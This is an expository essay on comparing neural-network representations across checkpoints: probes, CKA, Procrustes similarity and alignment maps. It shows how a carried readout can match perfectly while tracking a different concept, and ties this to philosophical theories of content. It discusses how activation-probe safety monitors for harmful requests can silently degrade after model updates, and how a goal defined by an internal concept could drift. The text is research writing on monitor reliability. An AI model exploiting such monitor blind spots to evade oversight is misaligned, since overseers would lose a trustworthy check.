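# When a neural network's representation looks the same but means something else: re-encoded and replaced concepts

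## Directions, readouts and the scores that compare them

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can read some concepts from these lists. For a concept such as "this request is harmful", they look for a direction in the space of the numbers that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, and use it as a detector. Further training changes the numbers, so researchers who want to keep the detector must find its counterpart in the new version of the network, usually by comparing the geometry of the two sets of numbers. This comparison can yield a near-perfect match even when the matching direction no longer represents the old concept.

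Suppose a network sorts photographs of fruit, and one direction in it scores ripe fruit high and unripe fruit low. After more training, the direction's closest geometric match in the network scores red fruit high instead. The comparison does not reveal this change because almost every fruit in it is either ripe and red, like a ripe tomato or cherry, or unripe and green. Ripeness and redness differ only in less common examples, such as a ripe green pear or an unripe blackberry, which is red.

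### Reading a concept from a network

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. We can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) worked with language models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries, but the fruit example needs only two.

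A *readout* is a fixed vector of weights, w, with one weight for each entry of the activation x. The score is the dot product of w and x, often plus a constant. When x changes, only the part of the change along w affects the score. A *linear probe* is a readout trained as a linear classifier on labelled examples. A simpler way to get a readout is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones.

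A readout is named after the labels of its training examples. Its *referent* is the property its score tracks, which may differ from the name. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe from safe requests, then ran them on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A readout's name and referent can therefore differ within a single network, before any further training.

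A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a network at one moment of its training. One reason to carry a readout from one checkpoint to the next is monitoring. Probes began as a way to find out what information a linear classifier can extract at each layer, and have since become working safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Developers keep changing the models they deploy, and training a new probe for every release would mean collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe again. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) says that developers usually leave the monitor unchanged when they compress or fine-tune the model. Duan found that compression did little damage to monitors but that fine-tuning often damaged them.

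The other, more ambitious reason comes from AI alignment, where some proposals would define a system's goal by a concept in the system's own model of the world, so that the system pursues whatever the concept refers to. A system that keeps learning will revise that model, and the goal has to follow the concept through the revision. Alignment researchers discuss this difficulty as the "pointers problem" and "ontological crisis". If the concept shifts from ripeness to redness, a monitor that uses it will raise some false alarms and miss some cases, whereas a system that has it as a goal would go out and pick red, unripe blackberries.

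### What a rotation does to a readout

Let the network describe each fruit by two numbers, and take four fruits at three possible checkpoints.

| | Ripe tomato | Ripe cherry | Unripe tomato | Unripe cherry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Rotated | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Reshaped | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

In the original checkpoint, the first number represents ripeness and the second represents size. The readout w = (1, 0) returns the first number, so it gives ripe fruit 2 and unripe fruit −2. In the rotated checkpoint, every point has moved a quarter turn about the origin. The same readout now gives both tomatoes −1 and both cherries 1, so it detects small fruit. The rotated checkpoint still contains all the information about ripeness, because the readout (0, 1) recovers the old scores exactly.

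An *alignment map* leads to this new readout without labels. One runs the same inputs, the *anchor set*, through both checkpoints and fits a function that sends the activations of one onto those of the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this between language models of different families. They fitted their maps on neutral text, with no concept labels. Write h for an activation in the old model and h′ for the activation of the same input in the new one. If the fit gives h ≈ Mh′ + b, with a matrix M and an offset b, then the old score is

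w·h ≈ w·(Mh′ + b) = (Mᵀw)·h′ + w·b.

The *carried readout* is therefore Mᵀw, where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix. The last term is constant, so it does not affect how the readout ranks inputs. For the fruit, M undoes the quarter turn and Mᵀw is (0, 1). A *refitted readout* is fitted to fresh labelled examples on the new checkpoint.

The same method works between networks of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers probes from a language model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Anchor sets vary considerably. Sadeghi and Becker's neutral sentences have no particular connection to the concepts they transferred, whereas *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses 315 prompts from the monitor's own training data and describes each activation by its angular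 distances from them. In both cases, only the anchor set constrains the fit.

Rotations matter because training can rotate a layer's activations without changing the network's outputs. Let the matrix X hold the activations, one row per input, and let the next layer multiply X by its weights W. If training turns X into XQ, where Q is a rotation, and turns W into QᵀW, the product XQQᵀW is still XW, so every later computation stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score for comparing networks should stay the same when the activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled.

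The cancellation works for any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, but Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons against using a score that ignores every invertible transformation. First, such a score returns the same value for any two full-rank sets of activations once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent progresses fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Rotating the inputs does not affect gradient descent in a linear network, and in other networks it leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged if the starting weights favour no direction.

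Real updates can turn the directions in a model's representations. Tsatsos compared base models with their successors and found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. In some cases a score should not ignore rotation, because the axes have fixed meanings that rotation would scramble. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the example of word representations with axes such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

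### Two scores, worked on four fruits

*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares two checkpoints without fitting a map between them. We first shift each set of points so that its mean is zero, as the fruit points' mean already is. We then take the dot product of every pair of activations within each checkpoint, which gives a table of how similar the inputs are to one another in that network. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two such tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

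In the original checkpoint, the ripe tomato has a dot product of 5 with itself, 3 with the ripe cherry, −3 with the unripe tomato and −5 with the unripe cherry. The other three rows of the table of dot products contain the same four numbers in a different order. The rotated checkpoint has an identical table, so CKA is exactly 1. In the reshaped checkpoint, the ripe tomato's row is 5, −3, 3, −5. Multiplying matching entries of the original and reshaped rows and adding the products gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, while doing the same for either row with itself gives 68. The other rows give the same sums, so CKA is 32/68, or about 0.47.

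The reshaped points occupy the same four places as the rotated ones. Only the assignment of fruits to places differs, and with it the distances: the two ripe fruits lie 2 apart in the original and rotated checkpoints but 4 apart in the reshaped one. Kornblith and colleagues' formula gets the same number without the full table:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the original and reshaped checkpoints this is 128/272, again 0.47.

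*Procrustes similarity* does fit a map. One centres both sets of points, scales each to the same total size, finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set as close as possible to the other, and measures how well they then coincide. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, give a closed form, which for a finite set of inputs is

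Procrustes(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖₊ / √(‖X‖² · ‖Y‖²).

Here ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. *Geometric Stability* (2026) instead defines the score by the misfit left after the best rotation, which agrees with this definition for point sets of equal size. Each set of fruit points has a total squared length of 20. For the original and rotated checkpoints, the singular values are 16 and 4, so the similarity is 20/20 = 1. For the original and reshaped checkpoints, they are 8 and 8, so the similarity is 16/20 = 0.8.

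The two scores can thus differ widely on the same data, so a score of 0.8 means little without the name of the measure. Sample size also matters. Pospisil and colleagues showed that with many dimensions and few inputs, the best rotation partly fits chance patterns, so the usual estimate makes two networks look more alike than they are. In their analysis, halving the error takes about four times as many inputs.

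Both scores are related to how closely the best linear readouts from two networks agree. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) take an arbitrary list of target values, one per input, and fit the best linear readout for it in each network, with a penalty on large weights. They then measure how closely the two readouts' outputs agree. Linear CKA is the normalised average of this agreement over lists of random, uncorrelated values. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the best readouts, though not the other way round.

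High scores are therefore good evidence that two checkpoints support similar readouts on the inputs compared. But "ripe" and "red" have the same targets for the four fruits, so a checkpoint that computes redness can assign each fruit exactly the same point as one that computes ripeness. CKA and Procrustes similarity are then both 1.

### Four things that can happen to the ripeness readout

The rotated checkpoint is a case of *re-encoding* if its second number still tracks ripeness for every kind of fruit, because a different direction then represents the same concept. Like the old readout, the carried readout (0, 1) gives the green pear a high score and the red blackberry a low one.

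In a *replacement*, the direction or its geometric match now represents a different concept. The carried readout is again (0, 1) and again gives the tomatoes and cherries scores of 2 or −2, but the blackberry now scores high and the pear low. The network may still represent ripeness along another direction that the alignment map did not select.

Further training may also correct a mistake the network made about fruit, such as treating green pears as unripe. The pear's score then rises, but the readout still tracks ripeness. This is a *belief change*, in which the concept stays the same but the network classifies some cases differently. It can resemble a replacement because the scores of individual fruits change in both, and philosophers dispute how sharply a change of meaning can be separated from a change of belief.

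The last case is *loss* of the concept. Suppose the later training rewards only sorting fruit by size, and the first number shrinks to zero for every fruit. Ripe and unripe tomatoes then share one point, ripe and unripe cherries share another, and no readout can separate ripe from unripe. The scores do change in this case. Between the original checkpoint and this one, CKA is about 0.24 and Procrustes similarity is about 0.45.

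Refitting a probe helps to distinguish loss from re-encoding. When Duan trained new probes on updated models, they recovered most of the performance that the old probes had lost, and Duan concluded that the signal had drifted rather than disappeared. Refitting is less reliable for detecting that one concept has replaced another. If the labeled examples are tomatoes and cherries, which redden as they ripen, a refitted "ripeness" probe would succeed on a network that computes only redness.

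A *disagreement input* is one on which the old concept and the suspected substitute give different answers. In the fruit example, a blackberry would show whether redness has replaced the old concept. But choosing such an input requires already suspecting the substitute, and the network may have shifted to a property that nobody has named. On the ordinary fruit, re-encoding and replacement can produce the same activations, alignment map and carried scores, so distinguishing them requires other observations.

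## What similarity scores and alignment maps leave out

No score or alignment map computed from two checkpoints' activations on ordinary fruit could distinguish re-encoding from replacement. Some replacements change the activations on the anchor set too little to show up in a sum over many dimensions, and others don't change them at all.

### What goes into a score

Klabunde and colleagues define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two tables of activations, one from each network on the same inputs, and returns a number. Let X be the old checkpoint's table for the anchor set. Suppose further training could lead to either of two networks, one that still computes ripeness and one that computes redness, and that both produce the same table Y on the anchor set. Both networks then get the same score, because the score depends only on X and Y. This is true of any measure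 that fits the definition, including CKA, Procrustes similarity and measures not yet invented. The alignment map also depends only on X and Y, so both networks get the same map and the same carried readout.

The tables don't show what caused an activation. A network may place the ripe tomato at (−1, 2) because the photograph shows soft skin or because it shows a red surface, and the entry in Y is the same either way. The tables also leave out the next layer's weights, so a network whose next layer doesn't use the ripeness direction can have the same score as one whose final answer depends on it. They leave out the readout w too, so CKA between two checkpoints is the same whichever concept the researcher wants to follow.

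The effect is easiest to check at a network's output, where each column has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues point out that any measure that ignores the order of the neurons treats two classifiers as equivalent even when they assign 100% probability to different classes. Suppose one network outputs (1, 0) for ripe fruit and (0, 1) for unripe fruit, and another does the reverse. Swapping two columns is a reflection, so CKA and Procrustes similarity both equal 1 even though the networks disagree about every fruit. One can catch this at the output by comparing the columns directly, but the columns of hidden layers usually have no agreed meaning.

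### How to carry a readout, and how to carry a vector to add

The carried readout Mᵀw came from a map M that sends new activations to old ones. Suppose we instead know the map in the direction of training, h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Then h = A⁻¹h′, and the old score is

w·h = w·(A⁻¹h′) = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The carried readout is A⁻ᵀw, the same vector as before, because M = A⁻¹.

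Researchers also *steer* networks by adding a vector v to an activation to change what the network does. This vector follows a different rule: since A(h + v) = h′ + Av, the vector to add in the new network is Av. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) examines when two networks that solve the same task must share their individual units, and one of its proofs uses the same two rules. When a matrix T maps one network to another, the proof multiplies a unit's output vector by T to move it forward, and input weights by Tᵀ to move them back.

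The two rules, w → A⁻ᵀw for readouts and v → Av for added vectors, give the same result for every vector only if A is a rotation or a reflection (A⁻ᵀ = A). If A also rescales everything uniformly, the results differ only in length. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The vector (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 2) as a readout and (2, 1/2) as an added vector, and these point 62° apart. The readout's first weight shrinks because activations in that coordinate have doubled, and the added vector's first entry doubles to match them. Applying both rules preserves the effect of steering on the score, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v. A researcher who fits a rotation assumes that reading and steering directions transform in the same way, and only intervention experiments can measure how far they differ in a trained model.

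Real fits are inexact. For a given input, let r = h − (Mh′ + b) be the misfit. Taking the dot product with w gives

w·h = (Mᵀw)·h′ + w·b + w·r.

Apart from the constant, the carried score differs from the old score by exactly w·r, the part of the misfit along the old readout. If r were zero on every input the network could receive, the carried readout would rank all inputs as the old one did, so a replacement could not show up on any input.

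Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove a more general guarantee in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. "Usable information" is what a predictor of limited power, such as a linear one, can extract. They fix a family of allowed maps and count two representations as fully similar if maps in the family can reconstruct each from the other without loss. If combining two allowed maps always yields another allowed map, fully similar representations serve equally well for every task whose answer the input determines. Their experiments compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As reconstruction quality approached 1, so did the probability that one network's later layers could use the other's activations and keep at least 95% of the usual accuracy.

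Almudévar and Ortega require reconstruction in both directions because one network may contain more than the other. A network that represents both ripeness and redness can reconstruct one that represents only ripeness, but the reverse fails. Reusing an old readout on a new network requires only a map from the new representation to the old one. The readout is guaranteed to carry over only if that map reconstructs the old representation without loss on all the inputs that matter.

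### A concept with little variance

Suppose a network describes fruit with ten uncorrelated numbers. The first has variance 10 and the other nine have variance 1. The tenth represents ripeness. Further training leaves the first nine unchanged and replaces ripeness with something that also has variance 1 but is uncorrelated with all ten original numbers, such as whether the photographer was indoors.

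We divide each matrix product by the number of inputs. XᵀX and YᵀY then each have one 10 and nine 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the squared entries of each add up to 100 + 9 = 109. YᵀX has one 10, eight 1s and a 0 on its diagonal, because the new property does not correlate with ripeness, and its squared entries add up to 108. CKA is therefore 108/109, or about 0.991. Procrustes similarity is the sum of the singular values, 10 + 8 + 0 = 18, divided by the total variance of 19, or about 0.947.

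The alignment map is misleading here. To reach the total of 18, the best rotation or reflection has to send each of the nine unchanged coordinates to itself. Rotations and reflections keep perpendicular axes perpendicular, so the old ripeness axis has to map to the one remaining axis, in either its positive or negative direction. Depending on that direction, the "ripeness" readout carried over by the map now detects either indoor or outdoor photographs.

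If the substitute correlates with ripeness at 0.9, as redness might, the zero in YᵀX becomes 0.9 and the scores rise further.

| Ripeness coordinate | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Correlation between old and carried scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New concept, correlation 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| New concept, uncorrelated | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0 |
| New concept, uncorrelated; largest variance 100 instead of 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0 |

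CKA reacts less than Procrustes similarity because it squares the variances. Ripeness makes up 1/19 of the total variance but only 1/109 of the total of squared variances. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports the same difference in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers removed the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once a measure put the damaged layer further from the original than two BERT models trained from different random starts were from each other. CKA detected the damage only after they had removed 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it after they had removed about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy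 was 70%.

The positive results about these scores are compatible with the example because they concern averages over targets. For the ten-coordinate network, with the random targets that Harvey and colleagues used and the weight penalty that corresponds to CKA, the average squared difference between the outputs of the two checkpoints' best readouts is 2/109 of the average squared output, or less than 2%. For the single target "ripeness", the figure is 100%, because the new checkpoint's best linear readout returns zero for every fruit.

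Their guarantee for Procrustes distance also concerns this average. Scale both sets of activations to a total variance of 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance, so that P² is 2 minus twice the Procrustes similarity, and let D² be the average squared difference between readout outputs. Harvey and colleagues prove that

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R measures how many dimensions the difference between the two similarity tables occupies. The upper limit is the guarantee, and the lower one adds that a small D forces a small P if R is also small. In the example R is 2, one dimension for the lost concept and one for the new one, P² is 2/19, and D² is 2/361, exactly at the lower limit. Yamins and Nayebi have a lemma that connects the scores in the other direction: a high linear CKA implies a low error for the best rotation with scaling. A high value of either score is thus real evidence about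 most of the variance, but no evidence about a concept that accounts for little of it.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the worst possible target, but that value is of little use when inputs outnumber neurons. Some targets then can't be decoded linearly at all, so the worst agreement is zero even between a network and itself. They suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could instead measure agreement on a target they choose.

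The natural way to test a carried readout is to run both checkpoints on further inputs and correlate the carried score with the old score, w·h. This requires no labels. In the ten-coordinate example the correlation is 0, so the replacement is obvious. Fitting an unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation makes it equally clear. The new activations don't help predict the old ripeness score, so the least-squares fit carries w to the zero vector, even though the map still explains 94.7% of the old variance overall. At a correlation of 0.9, the map explains 99% of the variance overall but only 81% along w. That shortfall is harder to interpret, because noise or a changed belief about some fruits could also cause it.

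### Anchor inputs on which the concepts agree

Checking the fit along w does not detect a replaced concept if the old concept and its substitute have the same value on every anchor input. For the tomatoes and cherries, the misfit r is zero, so the old and carried scores correlate perfectly. The misfit shows up only on a fruit outside the anchor set, such as the ripe green pear, whose score falls from 2 to −2, so w·r is 4.

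Adding ten thousand more tomatoes and cherries would not change these numbers, nor would testing the map on tomatoes and cherries left out of the fit. A summary score may hide even a few disagreement inputs. If they made up 1% of the anchor inputs, with ripe and unripe equally common, the old and carried scores would still correlate at 0.98. When researchers fit their maps on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, it is a matter of luck whether the text contains inputs that separate a particular concept from its likely substitutes. Experiments with networks trained on different cues can test how often this goes wrong.

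Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, state that two networks have identical tables of dot products over all possible inputs only if a single rotation or reflection relates their activations on every input. Identical tables on a finite set of test inputs do not establish that relation. According to the paper, the choice of test inputs can also mask or exaggerate a difference between the networks.

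Almudévar and Ortega's work on coarse and fine tasks helps explain which anchor inputs are informative. They prove that two representations that are equally good for a detailed task are also equally good for any coarser task that merges some of its categories, but the reverse does not hold. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images sorted into 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 broader ones. With rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in training, pairs of networks were at least as similar for the 20 broad classes as for the 100 narrow ones. An anchor set of tomatoes and cherries tests a coarse task, telling ripe red fruit from unripe green fruit, so two networks can agree on it completely while differing on the finer task of separating ripeness from colour.

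### Matching by shape alone

CKA and Procrustes similarity both rely on row i of each table belonging to the same input. Some measures in Klabunde and colleagues' survey ignore this pairing. They compute a property of each set of points separately, such as its intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many independent directions the points spread along locally), and then compare the results. These measures cannot distinguish the rotated fruit checkpoint from the reshaped one because the points in both occupy the same four places, whereas CKA separates the two clearly.

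The same ambiguity arises when we look for a concept's counterpart using its distances from other concepts, without shared inputs. Suppose four concepts lie at the corners of a square in both the old network and the new one. Of the 24 ways to pair the old corners with the new ones, eight preserve every distance: four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections. At most one of the eight pairs all the concepts correctly. Any given concept has its true partner in only two of them, one rotation and one reflection. Choosing at random among the eight would therefore find that partner one time in four, which is no better than guessing without the distances.

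Less symmetrical arrangements of points can be matched in fewer ways. The original fruit points form a rectangle whose long side runs along the ripeness axis, so the shape alone identifies that axis. It does not determine the axis's sign, because rotating the rectangle by 180 degrees maps it onto itself and swaps ripe with unripe. A set of points with no symmetry has only one perfect match, but if the set is nearly symmetrical, noise can make a wrong match fit as well as the right one. Paired inputs remove the ambiguity wherever they constrain the map. In the ten-coordinate example, they left the sign undetermined because the old ripeness axis correlated with nothing in the new network.

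A network's nonlinearities can also narrow the options. In a common type of network, each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line, so its response has a kink. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear maps match two networks exactly at two successive layers, on all the task's inputs, then every unit that the task uses in the first of those layers must correspond to a single unit in the other network, up to rescaling. A map that blended several units would put the kinks in the wrong places, and the match at the next layer would fail. From this they argue that hard tasks, which require many units, leave little room for different solutions. In the fruit example, the result depends on the task including pears and blackberries. It also concerns two networks that solve the same task, whereas further training often gives a network a new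 task.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Suppose a new network describes each fruit by three numbers that have nothing to do with fruit: (1, 0, 0) for the ripe tomato, (0, 1, 0) for the ripe cherry, (0, 0, 1) for the unripe tomato and (0, 0, 0) for the unripe cherry. A readout with weights (4, 4, 0) and a constant of −2 returns 2, 2, −2 and −2, which are the old ripeness scores. Other weights and constants would reproduce any other four scores, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the new network represents ripeness.

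A linear map with an offset predicts each old coordinate using one weight for each new coordinate and a constant. If there are no more anchor inputs than parameters per old coordinate, and the new activations are in general position, the map can fit any targets exactly. For activations with 3,584 entries, the narrowest that Tsatsos studied, this holds for up to 3,585 anchor inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes a related limit on Procrustes comparisons that first reduce both networks to the same number of dimensions. After centring, k inputs span at most k − 1 dimensions, so the comparison cannot use more than that. Rotations are safer than general linear maps because they preserve distances and so cannot fit arbitrary targets, although Pospisil and colleagues showed that they partly fit chance patterns.

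Testing the map on held-out inputs exposes this problem, because a map that has only memorised its anchors fails on a new tomato. A penalty on large weights also reduces the problem. Neither step helps with the green pear if all the held-out fruit are tomatoes and cherries.

Nonlinear maps also have a limitation that more data cannot remove: if the map is flexible enough, a high similarity score shows only that the new activations still contain the relevant information in some form. Almudévar and Ortega prove that enlarging the family of allowed maps never lowers the similarity between two representations. In their experiments, linear maps with an offset always gave higher similarity than rotations with scaling, which gave higher similarity than rotations alone. Among simple fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score for rotations with scaling (R² = 0.937), so it belongs near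 the strict end of this range.

Suppose the new network computes redness but also keeps detailed information about each fruit's texture and species. A deep nonlinear map could compute ripeness from texture and species, and the carried readout would then be correct even for green pears. That would make the readout a good monitor, but it would not show that the network still has a concept of ripeness, because the map would be computing ripeness itself.

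### Low scores for equivalent codes

Similarity scores can also fall when nothing important has changed. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show this with four neurons that encode an angle on a circle. The neurons' preferred angles are spaced 90° apart, and each neuron's activity is the cosine of the difference between the stimulus and its preferred angle, or zero if that cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred angles by the same amount produces an equally good code. Subtracting the activities of opposite neurons gives two coordinates of the stimulus, so a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly after any rotation.

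The table of dot products nevertheless changes. Suppose the test stimuli and the neurons' preferred angles are both at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each stimulus then activates one neuron, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is zero. If the preferred angles turn by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons equally. Neighbouring stimuli now share one neuron, so their dot product rises to 1/2. CKA between the two codes on these stimuli is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

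Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all angles alike. A linear readout can separate the two horizontal stimuli (0° and 180°) from the two vertical ones in the first code but not in the second. The difference CKA detects is therefore real, but whether it matters depends on the network's task.

The effect shrinks as neurons are added. For neurons that each respond to half the circle, the range over which a dot product between test stimuli can vary, relative to its maximum, falls from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.025 with 16. Training can undo this reduction. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, noisy training aligned 15 neurons into four groups, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four. They also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated versions of one image. CKA between pairs of networks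 fell steeply as their codes differed more in orientation (a correlation of −0.91), while reconstruction error showed no clear relation to orientation. CKA values from three standard pretrained image models also varied with the rotation of the images. The paper presents this as proof that the effect can occur in such models, not as a measure of how common it is.

Yamins and Nayebi describe an even simpler case, in which one unit is copied several times and its outgoing weight is divided among the copies. The next layer receives exactly the same signal, but the copied feature counts for more in the similarity table. For two uncorrelated features of equal variance, ten copies of one lower CKA with the original to 0.77, and more copies bring it towards 0.71.

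The ten-coordinate network, which had lost the concept of ripeness altogether, scored 0.991. Any cut-off low enough to accept the copied unit or the turned circle would also accept that network.

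## What would make two directions stand for the same concept

We can call a similarity score misleading only if we have some other standard for when two directions represent the same concept. In the fruit example, we stipulated that one checkpoint computed ripeness and another computed redness, but nobody stipulates what a direction in a trained network represents. Philosophers have long asked what makes a mental state represent one thing rather than another, and four of their answers also apply to directions. Under all four, a pure rotation preserves the concept, but they differ on other changes, so evidence that a concept was replaced under one criterion may not be evidence of replacement under another.

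### Position among other concepts

In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that neural networks represent similar meanings with nearby activations. On this view, "plum" and "cherry" are close in meaning because their activations lie close together, and two people share a concept if it occupies the same position among their other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this view *state-space semantics* and objected that we can compare positions only if we already know what the axes mean. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) uses a space of faces as an example. Nearness in this space may predict which faces look alike if one axis is the width of the nose, but not if that axis is the owner's weight. To compare two people's spaces, we would first have to establish that their axes mean the same, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to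 explain.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose that two points represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their spaces. Their measurement does not use the axes. They record each network's activations for the same inputs, compute the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, and the same transformations leave this correlation and CKA unchanged. For the four fruits, the original checkpoint's correlation is 1 with the rotated checkpoint and −0.16 with the reshaped one.

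Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light readings in four different encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell liken to the senses of different species. Networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87. For three of the four encodings, networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8. The fourth encoding numbered the samples in an order grouped by colour, and its networks matched the others less well. In a second experiment, the correlation between these networks and networks trained on the full light readings was only about 0.3, although both kinds had learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. Taken strictly, though, their criterion would imply that the two kinds of network had different colour concepts.

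Fodor and Lepore replied that the measure compares the wrong spaces. Its axes are the activity levels of neurons, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties such as weight or hardness, and a match between brain states does not establish a match between contents. A match on semantic axes would not be enough either. If your concept of a rock and mine agree on hardness, colour and weight, but you also have an axis for how animate things are and place rocks higher on it than turtles, it is doubtful that we share the concept.

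Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids the need to interpret axes, but only because every point is labeled with the input that caused it, which connects the activations to the world. Fodor and Lepore raise this issue against Churchland, who by their account lets causal connections fix the meaning of the axes. They argue that if a causal connection to red things can give the redness axis its content, a causal connection to dogs could give the concept of a dog its content directly, and the concept's position in the space would be unnecessary.

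### What the state carries information about

According to the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 account, a state carries the information that a fruit is ripe if, given the state and the background conditions, the fruit is certain to be ripe. Defining a readout's referent as the property its score actually tracks is a looser version of this idea, because it requires correlation instead of certainty.

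The main problem for this criterion is that it leaves no room for error. Feser (2010) describes a grandmother with poor eyesight who sees the dog and says that the cat is on the mat. Her word still means "cat", so what she says is false. But if a word meant whatever causes people to use it, hers would mean "cat, or dog seen by someone with poor eyesight", and she would be right. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. In the same way, a ripeness readout that gives an unripe blackberry a high score would represent "ripe, or an unripe blackberry", so it could never be wrong. According to *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), any theory that derives content from causes or information needs a principled way to exclude states that arise in the wrong circumstances.

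Dretske's later answer is that a state acquires the function of indicating one condition during learning, and misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that this appeal to learning does not guarantee that error is possible. It can fall short in neural networks. If a network learns only from tomatoes and cherries, its training does not favour a state that indicates ripeness over one that indicates redness, so that training does not determine whether a high score for a red, unripe blackberry is an error.

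Fodor offered a different solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. Dogs can cause "cat" thoughts only because cats do. If cats stopped causing them, dogs would stop too, but if people learned to recognise dogs at dusk, cats could still cause "cat" thoughts. Similarly, a readout that responds to the colour of fruit gives ripe tomatoes high scores only because it gives red things high scores, and it would still do so if none of the red things were ripe. Under Fodor's theory, the readout therefore represents redness, however its training examples were labelled. Applying the theory requires knowing how the network would respond to fruit that breaks the usual pattern, such as the green pear.

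A person can think of a dog when no dog is present without making a mistake. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who does so because of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Language models receive only text, so a researcher studying what a readout tracks has to decide whether it should respond to a request for something harmful, to any mention of harm, or to both.

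### How the rest of the network uses the state

Ruth Millikan argued that a representation's content depends on what uses it rather than on what causes it. In her example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others. Most slaps may be false alarms, so a slap can be poor evidence of danger, but it still means danger because the other beavers' response, diving for cover, serves its purpose only when there is danger. On Millikan's account, a state's content is the condition that must hold for its users to succeed in the way that explains why they came to respond as they do. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says this account explains error easily, which he counts as an advantage over other naturalistic theories. He also notes the drawback that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts, so two brains in identical states can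 differ in what they represent.

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to these accounts is that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies and therefore food. Natural selection favoured the state that triggers the snap, but that alone does not settle whether the state represents a fly, food or a small, dark thing. Millikan says it represents food, because food explains the success of whatever uses the state, and a frog that swallows a pellet gains nothing. Karen Neander, another defender of function-based theories, says it represents a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system is built to detect. The same choice arises for a fruit sorter whose customers want ripe fruit but whose early layers respond to colour.

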